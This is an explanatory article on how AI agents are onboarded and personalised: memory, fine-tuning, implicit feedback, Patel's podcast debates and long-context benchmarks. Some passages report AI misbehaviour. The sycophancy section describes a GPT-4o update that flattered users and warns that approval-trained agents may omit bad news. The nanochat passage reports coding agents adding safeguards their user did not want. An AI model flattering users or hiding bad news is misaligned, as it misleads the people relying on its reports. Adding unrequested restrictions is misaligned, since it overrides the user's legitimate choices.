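# Onboarding and personalisation of AI agents: how a general model learns what one user or workplace wants

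## What an AI agent has to learn about a person and a job

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. For example, it may continue a question with an answer, or a request for code with code. An AI agent is a language model that works over many steps with tools such as files, a browser or a command line. Most agents do single tasks on request, but an AI coworker would hold a continuing role in an organisation with little supervision, as an employee does.

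An agent starts such a role with general knowledge, such as how double-entry bookkeeping works, but without local knowledge, such as who its manager is. Human newcomers have the same gap and close it through onboarding, the period in which they learn the facts, people and working methods of a particular job. Personalisation is narrower and means fitting a model's behaviour to one user's preferences and circumstances. Both are hard with an AI model, and much of the difficulty comes from how the model runs.

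### Why each session starts from nothing

A model consists of weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed while people use the model. It reads and writes text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. The text it can read at one time is its context window, and one continuous run with one context window is a session. In Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, the window holds all the information the model has about the session, including the user's instructions, the files it has opened, and its earlier replies.

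To write a reply, the model computes one token from its weights and the context, adds that token to the context, and repeats, without changing its weights. A user who asks for shorter sentences will get them for the rest of the session because the request stays in the context, which the model processes at every step. Researchers call this in-context learning. When the session ends, the context is lost, and the next session starts with the same weights. According to Anthropic's documentation, each Claude Code session "begins with a fresh context window".

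A stateful agent has access to past experience because the surrounding software saves information and puts it where the model can use it. An agent without that access is stateless. A chatbot that greets a user by name after a month's absence is usually reading a saved note. Developers could instead update the model's weights slightly after each day's work, but this is rare in practice. *Memento-Skills* (2026), which proposes a way for agents to learn from stored skills, attributes this rarity to the cost and complexity of continual updates.

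### One weekly report

Suppose Marta manages customer support for a chain of furniture shops and wants an agent to prepare a report every Monday. The agent has to learn her preferences, facts about the workplace, and how the work is done there. Some of this is in documents. People know other parts but have never written them down, and there are parts that even Marta could not put into words.

| | Written down | Known but unwritten | Marta could not say if asked |
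|---|---|---|---|
| What Marta prefers | One page, complaints before sales | She skips the charts when she reads on her phone | How worrying a bad number should sound |
| What is true in this workplace | What each column in the support database means | The Porto shop enters its tickets a day late, so its Sunday figure is always too low | Which figures look wrong to her before she has checked them |
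| How the work is done here | The directors get the report by noon | Finance expects to see the refund total before the directors do | When a bad week calls for a phone call to the shop first |

The differences between the rows matter because mistakes in each do different damage. Putting charts in the wrong place irritates Marta, a wrong figure for Porto misleads the directors, and a refund total that hasn't gone through finance starts a quarrel. The rows also go out of date at different times. Marta's preferences stop applying when she changes jobs, while the Porto problem lasts until someone there changes the habit behind it.

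The second and third columns together make up tacit knowledge, which people use in their work but have not written down. How much of a job depends on it is disputed. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) argues that large organisations already have vast amounts of what agents need in process diagrams, operating procedures and policies written for human readers. On this view, the task is to gather and convert this material once for all agents, because separate instructions for thousands of agents would soon become inconsistent. *Hivemind* (2026) argues that AI is already very good at combining written knowledge, but that the knowledge colleagues pick up from one another remains largely unaddressed. Both seem right about the kind of knowledge they discuss. An agent could learn about the late tickets in Porto by asking the right person one question, but not by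 converting every document in Marta's firm.

Asking questions doesn't help with the third column, but people act on knowledge they cannot state, and their actions leave a record. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could work from that record in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They used real tutoring exchanges in which a child makes a mistake in mathematics, each with a reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert teacher. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues instead gave 320 exchanges to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to extract a guide to how the experts think. GPT-4o then replied to new mistakes using one guide or the other. On a ten-point scale, its replies scored 0.25 points higher with the behaviour-based guide than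 with the interview-based one. When human novices used the guides, the behaviour-based one narrowed the gap between novice and expert by about half a point more.

The result is encouraging but rather narrow. Language models did the scoring, and the clear gains were in how caring the replies sounded. The two guides did not reliably differ in usefulness. The bigger problem for Marta is that collecting 320 examples would take her more than six years at one report a week.

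### Where the learning can be kept

Whatever Marta tells the agent during a session goes into the current context, where the agent can use it immediately without any preparation. But it takes up room, and models recall less accurately as the context window fills, so Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* treats context as a finite resource. The agent loses this information when the session ends. It can lose some of it earlier, because software often replaces the older part of a long session with a summary, which may omit details that seemed trivial at the time.

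Stored notes are the simplest form of agent memory, which is information kept outside the model for later sessions to read. Claude Code loads two kinds at the start of every session: instructions that people write and notes that the model writes from their corrections. Anthropic advises users to add a line when they find themselves repeating a correction from an earlier session, or when a new teammate would need the same information. Every line takes up space in the model's context, and Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines per file because the model follows longer files less reliably. Notes last until someone deletes them, even if they are outdated, contradict each other or were wrong from the start. AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview from an industry foundation for AI agents, gives the example of a user who picks the programming language Python for one prototype, which does not amount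 to stating a lasting preference. Some systems reread past records between sessions to correct and reorganise the notes. This is generally called offline consolidation, though Anthropic calls it dreaming.

A searchable archive can hold far more, including every old report, email and transcript. Retrieval means searching such an archive and placing only the matching pieces in the context window. Storage is cheap, and nobody has to decide in advance what will matter. But the agent must think to search, use the right search terms, and recognise when a rule it finds is outdated. Anything the search misses is unavailable to the agent for that session, even though it is still in the archive.

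The last place to store what an agent learns is the model's weights. Fine-tuning is further training that changes some or all of the weights. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains for one user or task and attaches to an unchanged model. Knowledge in the weights uses no context and needs no search, but adding it requires a training run, and *Learning to Remember* (2026) points out that it is hard to audit and delete. If Marta objects to something the agent has learned about her, nobody can simply find it in the weights and remove it.

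A firm's fine-tuned model can also be shut down on a schedule that the firm does not control. OpenAI, for example, shuts down fine-tuned models together with their base model. A firm that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will lose the result on 14 January 2027. By then it cannot repeat the training on a newer model through the same service, because OpenAI will have stopped accepting new self-serve fine-tuning jobs eight days earlier. Notes and archives are easier to move to a new model. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a study of agents whose weights never change, found that experience stored by one model also helped another.

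*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that large context windows do not make the other places unnecessary, because a longer window does not persist across sessions and offers no way to delete a particular item or control who may see it. Marta's firm would care about controlling access as soon as the agent worked for two managers.

### Why not retrain the model for each user

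Developers adapt models to tasks by training them further on thousands of examples, but a single user like Marta supplies only a handful. *PRISP* (2026), which proposes a method for such users, reports that existing methods often fail when examples are this scarce. In *Aplaud* (2026), another method of personalised training reached 79.4% accuracy on one test with all of each user's data, but only 69.1% with a tenth of it, which was lower than an adapter with no personalisation.

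The examples are also hard to interpret. Marta will seldom grade a report. She may forward it to a colleague, which is a good sign, or do nothing. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write the problem as a small equation:

Y = Y* × T

Here Y* is 1 if the user liked the response and 0 if not, T is 1 if the user is disposed to react and 0 if not, and Y is the reaction that the system can see. Y is 1 only when the user likes the response and also reacts, so a silent user may be satisfied or dissatisfied. Suppose Marta likes 80% of her reports and forwards a quarter of those. She forwards 20% of the total and leaves 80% alone. A training procedure that treated her silence as disapproval would be wrong about three quarters of the reports she left alone. Wang and colleagues correct for this by estimating the chance of liking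 and the chance of reacting separately, and they tested the method on public collections of rated answers with simulated silence. It is unclear whether one person's Monday reports provide enough information to estimate both.

Feedback that users put into words is clearer, but it can still be ambiguous. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, examined 109 real conversations with chatbots and found that complaints and corrections were common in the later turns, while praise was rare. Training on the content of the complaints helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. A correction shows what to change in the current reply, but not necessarily whether the change should apply to later ones. If Marta writes "put Porto first", she may mean this week or always.

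Training a model on a user's approval may teach it to seek approval. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had been trained with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra signal. The model became markedly more flattering, and the company began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names the ratings as one likely cause among several changes. Those ratings came from a great many users. When an agent learns from only one user, no one else's feedback dilutes that user's approval, and that user may prefer a report that leaves out bad news.

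Further training can also damage what the model already knew. Continual learning aims to avoid this, so that a model improves through a sequence of experiences without losing what it learned from earlier ones. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) taught a model a series of tasks and found that after five later updates it retained 19.3% of what it had learned from the first. Rehearsing old material alongside the new raised that to 84.8%. Engineers can therefore reduce forgetting, but they have to keep the old material and train the model on it again.

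The same paper argues that the main obstacle to such updates is the loss of certification. Benchmark results, security reviews and sign-offs all apply to one exact set of weights, so a changed model needs them again. Before releasing a ChatGPT update, OpenAI runs automated tests, sessions with expert testers, safety evaluations and a trial on a small share of users. These checks still missed the flattery, and the user trial is impossible for a model with only one user.

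The difficulty of serving a separate model to each customer used to be another strong objection, but it has weakened. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper in favour of personal models, argues that adapters add little overhead per user and that existing software can serve thousands of them from a single graphics processor. This answers the objection about computing resources, but not those about testing and the shortage of examples.

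An agent may still be able to learn from a single user. *Learning on the Job* concludes that the feedback from ordinary work is enough, as long as the lessons are stored outside the model's weights. One clear sentence about Porto in a note can correct the next report, whereas training would need many examples of the same correction. This works only if the note has been written and the agent reads it at the right moment and applies it.

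Suppose the report still opens with the wrong number in the tenth week. Marta's sense of what matters may be something no agent could learn from ten reports and a few remarks, however good the model. Perhaps the right note exists and the software failed to load it, which somebody can fix. Or perhaps nobody in Porto ever mentioned the late tickets, and the firm never gave the agent a way to ask. The three failures look the same to Marta. How soon agents can work as coworkers depends a good deal on whether the usual cause is a fundamental limit, unfinished engineering, or the habits of the people and firms involved.

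## Podcast editing tools and the argument that agents cannot learn on the job

Dwarkesh Patel hosts an interview podcast, often with AI researchers as guests, and employs people to edit it. By June 2025 he had spent over a hundred hours building small tools that used language models to do some of the editing work. The tools did a middling job and, unlike his editors, never improved. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) argued from this experience that AI would replace few office workers until models could learn on the job. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that could do almost any office job.

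### What the tools did

Patel wanted a model to rewrite automatically generated transcripts for readability, as a human editor would. He also wanted it to find passages worth posting as clips on Twitter, and to write essays with him one passage at a time. These are short tasks with text as both input and output, so they should suit a language model about as well as any work could. He rated the models five out of ten on these tasks.

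A new editor might start at five out of ten too. Patel's editors improved because they noticed small things, thought about what he and the audience responded to, and changed how they worked. With a model, he could change only the prompt between sessions, meaning the written instructions it receives at the start. He kept revising it, but this brought nowhere near the improvement he saw in employees.

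Feedback did work within a session. When Patel wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions for about the first four paragraphs were bad. He rewrote each paragraph from scratch, showed the model his version and told it bluntly what he thought of its draft. After that, the context held several rejected drafts alongside the versions he preferred, and the model's suggestions for the next paragraph could be good. When the session ended, the model lost what it had learned about his style.

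### From three tools to most office work

Patel thinks that people are useful at work mainly because they can build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise, and that raw intelligence matters less. Models do not do this from one session to the next, so a firm can have a very able model and still get little ordinary labour out of it. Claude 4 Opus, an Anthropic model, could technically rewrite Patel's transcripts, but he went on paying a person to do it because the person would learn his preferences. He estimated that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, had told him on the podcast that firms could automate white-collar work even without further progress, by collecting data on one task after another.

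Patel explains what is wrong with improving a prompt by comparing it to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student makes a mistake while playing. The teacher sends the student away, writes down what went wrong, and gives the notes to a new student who has never played. When that student fails, the teacher improves the notes for the next one. No one would learn to play this way, however good the notes became, because people learn by trying, listening and adjusting.

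The comparison is fair about the notes, but it understates the student's existing skill. A language model can already write, so it resembles a professional saxophonist who has never played with this band. Professionals do step in at short notice with written music and a few words from the bandleader. Recordings of earlier concerts would help them further, and a model can have the equivalent, such as old transcripts next to the edited versions. The newcomer would still lack the feel for the band that comes from playing with it for months, and that feel is what matters most to Patel.

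Patel also considered the obvious fix of letting a single session run for months and relying on Claude Code's summaries of the older parts. He found that after such a summary, Claude Code often reversed an improvement that the two of them had worked hard to find. The improvement was still in the code, but the summary left out the reason for it. Marta's agent could make the same kind of mistake. If its notes include the rule that finance sees the refund total first, but not the quarrel that started when someone skipped this step, the agent may skip it on a Monday when the report is late.

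Someone could fix that case by adding the reason to the notes. Patel's broader objection is that much of what people learn at work is lost when it is turned into text. He expected summaries to work better in software engineering, where most of the work is already text, than in other jobs.

### The new hire and the intern

The idea that models lack onboarding is older than Patel's essay. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described an "onboarding problem" in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was smart enough to do a good part of many people's jobs, but compared it to a smart new hire who had arrived five minutes earlier. That person has not yet read the company's documents or Slack messages or talked to anyone on the team, but is quite useful a month later.

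Aschenbrenner suggested that a very long context window might be enough to onboard a model. He thought that this, combined with more time to think and the ability to use a computer, would produce a "drop-in remote worker" that joins a firm much as a person does. He had some evidence that a model can learn a lot by reading. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a window of over a million tokens, had used a dictionary and grammar materials in its context to learn a language that hardly appears on the internet.

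Situational Awareness puts human thinking at about 100 tokens a minute, so a million tokens would be about 167 hours, or a little over four 40-hour weeks, which is roughly how long a new hire takes to become useful. But the estimate counts only the words a person thinks. It leaves out what an editor sees and hears in hours of footage, and it doesn't distinguish reading about a job from doing it. A new hire may get through the documents in the first week, which is the part Aschenbrenner's proposal addresses. Patel's complaint is about the next three weeks, which the new hire may spend making mistakes and hearing about them.

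Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar comparison in October 2025 in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said people should think of an agent as "an employee or an intern that you would hire", and that nobody would hire the agents of the time because they lacked intelligence in some respects, could not use computers well and could not be relied on to remember what they were told. This standard is close to that of an AI coworker. Willison (2025), in a piece with the same title, pointed out that it is a high one, and that coding agents had already arrived if an agent is defined more loosely as a model that is good at using tools step by step.

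Karpathy compared a model's context to working memory and its weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago. In the interview, Patel quantified the difference using the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3. Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights have room for only about 0.07 bits per token. For each token in its context, the model stores about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results, about 35 million times as much. This may partly explain why a model seems to learn so much faster from a conversation than from its training.

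The figure exaggerates what is lost when a session ends, though. A computer can recompute all those kilobytes from the text and the weights, so anyone who keeps the full text can restore the model to the same state. But the text then takes up room in every later session.

People don't have to keep a full transcript of their working lives. Karpathy said that something during sleep moves part of the day's experience into the brain, and that language models have no equivalent. He imagined a form of offline consolidation that would generate practice material from what had happened and use it to train an adapter for each person.

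### Whether learning is the usual limit

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of Patel's essay but thought that general confusion and difficulty with many-step work, rather than an inability to learn on the job, were holding agents back on most useful tasks. An agent with those weaknesses would still fail even with a perfect memory of the firm. In 2025, agents working alone on software did worse than people who had three hours for the task. People can learn little about a workplace in three hours, so a lack of experience is unlikely to explain the difference.

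Later events partly support Greenblatt. In February 2026 Patel said that models did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips, although he still had no way of teaching them. Presumably newer models were better at the task. The ratings are offhand, and the earlier rating of five covered all three tasks, so the two-point rise is only rough evidence. But it suggests that much of what looked like a failure to learn was a lack of general ability.

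The same progress will eventually make learning matter more, because as models get less confused, missing local knowledge will account for a larger share of the mistakes that remain. Greenblatt accepted that a lack of learning could well be what limits agents on Patel's podcast tasks. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz took a view between the two. He thought that outside coding, missing context and trouble with particular tasks, especially the details of using a computer, held agents back more than a lack of intelligence did, and that much of this could be solved quickly if someone put in the work.

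Greenblatt also disputed Patel's claim that further training is nothing like human learning. People mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, could work in much the same way if the rewards came from colleagues' comments and the model's own checks. On this view, models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each attempt, and both gaps can be measured. Greenblatt thought models were improving in both respects, and that some fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast problem, although this wasn't available as an easy feature.

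Karpathy's account of reinforcement learning shows how large the second difference was. To train a model on a mathematics problem, developers have it make perhaps a hundred attempts and check the final answers. If three are right, the training strengthens every step in those three, including wrong turns that the model later corrected. A person would make far fewer attempts and then think about which parts had worked. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Karpathy called the usual method "sucking supervision through a straw", because one bit of information at the end is used to adjust every step before it.

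Patel answered the fine-tuning proposal in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He described a dinner with a biologist whose work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table called this a textbook problem and said they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed what makes the biologist valuable. He argued that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that the biologist makes many small judgements like this one each day. Building a training process for every one of them would not be worthwhile, whereas a person needs only an explanation and some practice.

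Both of them could be right, depending on who has to build the training process. If engineers must do it by hand, few tasks in a laboratory justify the work. If a model could do it alone, the cost per task might become trivial, but the model would have to check its own work reliably, which Greenblatt says it can't do. Patel considered this possibility in June and thought it sounded really hard. The number of examples also matters, and a podcast provides more of them than Marta's weekly report. Editing one long interview involves many decisions about what to cut, and comparing the raw recording with the finished episode reveals all of them.

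### Whether reading can replace experience

Patel put his case to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in February 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He asked when an AI would be as good as a video editor who had spent six months learning what Patel and his audience liked. Amodei replied that a sufficiently advanced AI would go through Patel's earlier interviews, the history of edits and the reactions on Twitter, question him and his staff, and then do the job. He thought the obstacle was using a computer reliably. He recalled that scores on OSWorld, which tests this skill, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in a year and a quarter.

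This answer rests on a general argument that models may not need to learn on the job as people do. Training on a very wide range of material gives a model more knowledge than any person has, and skills that carry over to tasks it has never seen. In-context learning then supplies what is specific to the user or workplace. Amodei compared it to human learning on the job, but a little weaker and more short-term. A person would need days or weeks to read what fits in a million tokens. He thought the two together would get most of the way to AI as capable as "a country of geniuses in a data center", and might be enough to reach it. Anthropic was also working on continual learning, but he did not think AI's economic value depended on it.

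Patel saw a contradiction between such claims and what AI companies were paying for. They were buying large numbers of practice environments in which models learn to operate a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argued in December that much of this preparation is pointless if models will soon be able to learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. Amodei said the environments were meant to make models better in general, not to teach them every skill. He compared this with the step from GPT-1, which OpenAI trained largely on fiction, to GPT-2, which it trained on a broad collection of web pages. Only GPT-2 began to do well on kinds of text outside its training. A company would therefore have reason to buy many environments even if it expected models to learn on the job, so the spending is weaker evidence against such claims than Patel thought.

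Amodei's best evidence came from programming. Anthropic had engineers who no longer wrote any code, and he said that few people complained that Claude Code lacked a year's experience at the company. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the codebase, meaning all of a product's code, is a written record of the work. Amodei replied that this supported his view, because a new programmer may need six months to understand a codebase, while a model gets the same understanding in one session by reading the code into its context. He concluded that where a good record exists, reading it can do for a model what learning on the job does for people.

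Karpathy's experience with nanochat suggests that having the record in view may not be enough. Nanochat is a program of about 8,000 lines for building a simple chatbot, and Karpathy wrote it in an unusual style. When training a model on eight processors at once, most programmers use a standard component to combine the processors' results, but Karpathy had written his own. The agents he tried kept urging him to use the standard component and added safeguards he did not want. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that they misunderstood the code because they remembered too much about how people on the internet usually do things.

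So the broad training that Amodei relies on can keep an agent from applying local knowledge. Marta's agent, for example, could read the note about Porto and still treat Sunday's figure as complete because sales figures usually are. It is unclear how much this problem persisted after the models of 2025. Even that year, Karpathy got surprisingly good answers to some questions when he pasted the whole program into GPT-5 Pro, a stronger OpenAI model.

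Patel also doubted that context windows were long enough. He said that they had grown from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens between 2020 and 2023 but not much since, and that users saw models get worse as the context filled up. Six months of work might need 10 million or 100 million tokens. Amodei called this an engineering problem. A model may do badly with long contexts because its developers trained it on shorter ones, and they can train it on longer ones if the processors have enough memory for the intermediate results. An agent could then read more of its past work, but it would still need some other way to tell which remarks from those six months still apply.

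### Whether firms are just slow

In December 2025, Patel dismissed as "cope", a comforting excuse, another explanation for why agents do so little work, which is that firms are slow to adopt anything new. If models were like people, he argued, they would be much easier to onboard than people, because they could read a firm's entire Slack history and shared files in minutes and acquire whatever other copies had learned. A firm would also know what it was getting from another copy of a proven model, without the risk of a costly mistake that comes with hiring a stranger. Firms accept that risk and hire people all the time. Patel also borrowed the researcher Steven Byrnes's comparison with skilled and enterprising immigrants, who find a place in the economy quickly without waiting for it to reorganise around them.

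He also pointed out that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, about 10,000 times the revenue of AI companies at the time. He argued that firms willing to pay those wages would presumably pay for an equally good AI, so the models must be worth much less than the workers.

When Patel repeated the argument in February, Amodei answered that Claude Code is very easy to set up, yet large companies adopt such products many months later than start-ups do. Lawyers and security staff have to approve them, and managers have to justify the cost and plan how thousands of developers will get access. But Amodei also said he did not believe that AI was basically at AGI already, so the two disagreed less than it seemed. A delay of some months at large firms cannot account for a factor of 10,000, and Amodei did not claim that it could.

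Patel's reply is weaker on what happens inside the firm. Reading all of Slack in minutes is a great advantage when the answer is there, but it doesn't help with something like Porto's late tickets. Employers have long helped new employees find such things out by giving them a manager, colleagues and some patience in the first weeks. An agent given none of this could seem unable to learn.

### Was learning missing, or only poor in 2025?

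Patel's account of writing essays with a model counts against the strongest reading of his argument. After about four corrections the model could write more as he wanted, so it was able to learn his taste from feedback, but it had no way to keep what it learned. Everything it had learned from was text, so software could have saved the rejected drafts with his versions and loaded them before the next essay. Patel describes revising instructions, which is different from supplying examples. It is unclear whether four examples from one essay would have helped with an essay on another subject, or how many the model could use before they left too little room for the work itself.

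By September 2026 Patel's team was using something of this kind. He describes it in a paid advertisement for Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's company xAI, published with his *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He reports that the agent opens the transcript whenever an editor posts a rough cut, matches his notes to the moments they refer to, suggests edits using a file of his preferences, and sends him candidates for clips. An advertisement is poor evidence of quality, and people still review the results. But the team is putting into practice the kind of written notes that the saxophone comparison was meant to rule out, and the agent covers one of the three tasks from 2025.

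Models still could not do the whole job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said that OpenAI's GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor", referring to some of the most famous problems in mathematics. By then he had changed his mind about AI's overall pace and expected superintelligence by 2030, as he explained in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He had not changed his mind about video editing. His remark supports the first step of his original argument, that intelligence alone does not make someone useful in a particular job. It does not show that an inability to learn is the reason, because an editor also has to watch video and judge timing and expression, and a model might fail at that however long it had been in the job. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines,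 said more generally in the September discussion that progress keeps running into the places where a model's judgement is worse or where it cannot check itself well enough.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed argue in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that an essential kind of learning is missing. They hold that the world is far more complicated than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it will always be approximate and will need continuous updating. If they are right, no amount of training in advance will be enough. They have founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, so they have a stake in this answer, as Amodei has in the opposite one. Their argument shows that an agent must keep taking in new information, but not that the information has to go into the weights, since a note saying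 that Porto now enters its tickets on time is also an update.

Patel did not expect continual learning to arrive all at once. He compared it with in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated impressively in 2020 and developers were still improving years later. He expected an AI company to release an early form of continual learning in 2026, and thought it would be real progress but well short of what people can do.

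His hundred hours of work show that one determined user could not get the models of 2025 to improve at three simple tasks by rewriting their instructions. A test of whether they could have improved in some other way would give the same model the same job twice, once with several months of saved edits and comments and once without, and compare both results with those of a human editor who had worked through the same months.

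## Six simulated jobs and the limits of keeping everything in context

The simplest way to let an agent learn from experience is to keep every instruction, action, result and comment, and put the whole record into the context before the next piece of work. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with several kinds of agent memory by giving models six simulated jobs, once with their past experience and once without. The main finding was that keeping the full history worked better than using systems built for memory. This holds for some models and some jobs, and the benchmark provides little evidence about very long histories or histories that mix several kinds of work.

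### What a model does with earlier text

A language model processes text in layers, often several dozen of them. In each layer, every token gets three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes what the token needs from earlier text, the key describes what it has to offer, and the value is what it passes on. The model compares the newest token's query with the key of every earlier token and turns the matches into shares that add up to 1. Then it mixes the values in those proportions:

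output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is the value of token i and aᵢ is its share. This operation is called attention, and in-context learning depends on it. When Marta's agent is about to comment on Porto's Sunday figure, a three-week-old remark about late tickets can receive a large share and change what the agent writes. Irrelevant text takes some share too, which may be one reason a crowded context can make answers worse.

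The model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again for each new one. This takes a surprising amount of memory. Suppose a model has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads (separate sets of keys and values), and each key or value is a list of 128 numbers of 2 bytes each. One token then needs

80 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

with one 2 for the bytes and the other because there is both a key and a value. That is about 328 kB, or the 320 kilobytes that Patel quoted for Llama 3, in units of 1,024 bytes. A million tokens would need about 328 GB, which is more than four of Nvidia's H100 processors can hold, before counting the model itself. If each of Marta's reports involved 20,000 tokens of instructions, tables and drafts, her agent would get there in a year.

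Writing also gets slower as the context grows. For each new token, the processors read all the stored keys and values, so the work per token grows in proportion to the length of the context. Reading a long record from scratch is worse because the model compares every token with all those before it, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the comparisons. Some newer models reduce this work by having most layers attend only to nearby text or keep a fixed-size summary, but they usually retain some full-attention layers.

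Prompt caching avoids some of this processing. If a request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse the stored keys and values and process only what is new. This works well for an agent that only adds to the end of its history. Correcting a line near the beginning means the provider has to process everything from that line onward again, because the stored keys and values for the later text depend on the old version.

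Even with a cache, the model has to attend to the whole history whenever it writes. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) found that, for three open models with the earlier text already cached, a generated token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a context window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000. Longer histories take up more of the processors' memory, so a provider can serve fewer requests at once. Customers may not notice, since the advertised price per token is often the same at any length.

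### Finding a fact and learning from a record

The cost of a long context would matter less if models used everything in it. For years, the usual test was to hide a fact in a long document and ask the model for it, and the best models now do this almost perfectly. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on two harder abilities. State tracking means following a series of changes to work out the current situation, such as where the balls are after hundreds of cup swaps. Pattern learning means inferring a tendency from many examples. In one such test, the model reads how a simulated conference chair ranked earlier papers and has to rank new ones as that chair would.

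Marta's agent needs both state tracking and pattern learning. It needs state tracking to work out whether Porto still enters its tickets late after two changes of staff and one of software, and pattern learning to pick up how worried she wants it to sound when it reports a bad number.

As the input grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, models' scores for finding facts stayed fairly steady, but their scores for tracking changes and learning patterns fell, by 80% in the worst cases. At 512,000 tokens, leading models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 often did no better than simple guessing rules at tracking cups, coins or market orders. The decline in pattern learning is more surprising, because more examples should make a pattern easier to see. Some models improved up to a moderate length before getting worse. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B used a rule that fitted two examples and ignored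 the rest of the input.

Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code for state tracking, which makes the test harder than most office work. An agent with a command line could track the cups with a short program, but it is less clear what program could infer a conference chair's taste or Marta's.

Where the evidence sits in the context also matters. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and a specialised decision model called Jev all made least use of evidence near the middle. Jev's accuracy on one set of questions was 93.5% with 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% with around 20,000, although the longer questions may also have been harder. Length seems to hurt performance more when the task is harder. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several leading models handled about 128,000 tokens well on easy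 versions of a task, but their performance dropped sharply as the task got more complicated.

One response is to keep the history short. Belcak and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do long tasks in programming, research and customer service with the context limited to between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens. Whenever the context approached the limit, the model wrote a summary and continued from that. Accuracy stayed within about six percentage points of the full-history result, sometimes above it and sometimes below. Even when the models wrote a new summary after every action on two programming tests, accuracy fell by at most 3.3 points.

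In these tests the model knew its task when it chose what to keep, which limits how much the results can reassure anyone who, like Patel, has watched a summary lose the reason for a change. An agent that saves notes in March doesn't know what Marta will ask in June. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that sees a long series of coin tosses and later has to recall the result of one. No short summary can hold every toss, so they would keep the full record in a file the agent can search.

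### Six jobs with something to learn

Continual Learning Bench concerns this second situation, where an agent has to use experience from one problem to help with later ones. Each job is a sequence of separate problems that share a hidden structure. A model could not have learned this structure in training, and the instructions don't reveal it, but the agent can work it out from experience. Partway through, something in the agent's situation changes. Two or three specialists in each field checked that the work was realistic and that earlier problems taught something useful for later ones.

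| Job | Problems | What the agent can learn | What changes partway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in software | 19 | Where the main code and tests are | A second project replaces the first |
| Answering questions about a database | 40 | What the tables contain and how they store it | A migration renames and reformats parts of it |
| Playing poker | 120 | An opponent's fixed habits | The opponent changes four times |
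| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates and the effect of prices | The agent sees records from a different shop |
| Monitoring radio signals | 90 | Which channels transmitters use, even when silent | More channels become active |
| Estimating survival from an invented disease | 20 | Which traits affect survival across studies | Each new study measures different traits in a different group |

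The database job is the closest to onboarding. An agent gets 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon products and reviews, and may run up to 15 exploratory queries for each. The column names are abbreviations, such as "vrf" for a verified purchase. Prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for office products and musical instruments. One product group has no table of attributes and another has no table of categories, so a query that works for one group may fail for another. Many company databases have similar oddities, which employees learn about when they encounter them.

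The score for a correct answer is 1 minus the fraction of the query budget used, and a wrong answer scores zero. Suppose the budget is 15 queries and the question is how many electronics purchases were verified. An agent that has already identified the right table and column needs one query and scores 14/15, or about 0.93. An agent starting from nothing may need three queries and score 0.80. It then repeats the search when a similar question comes up.

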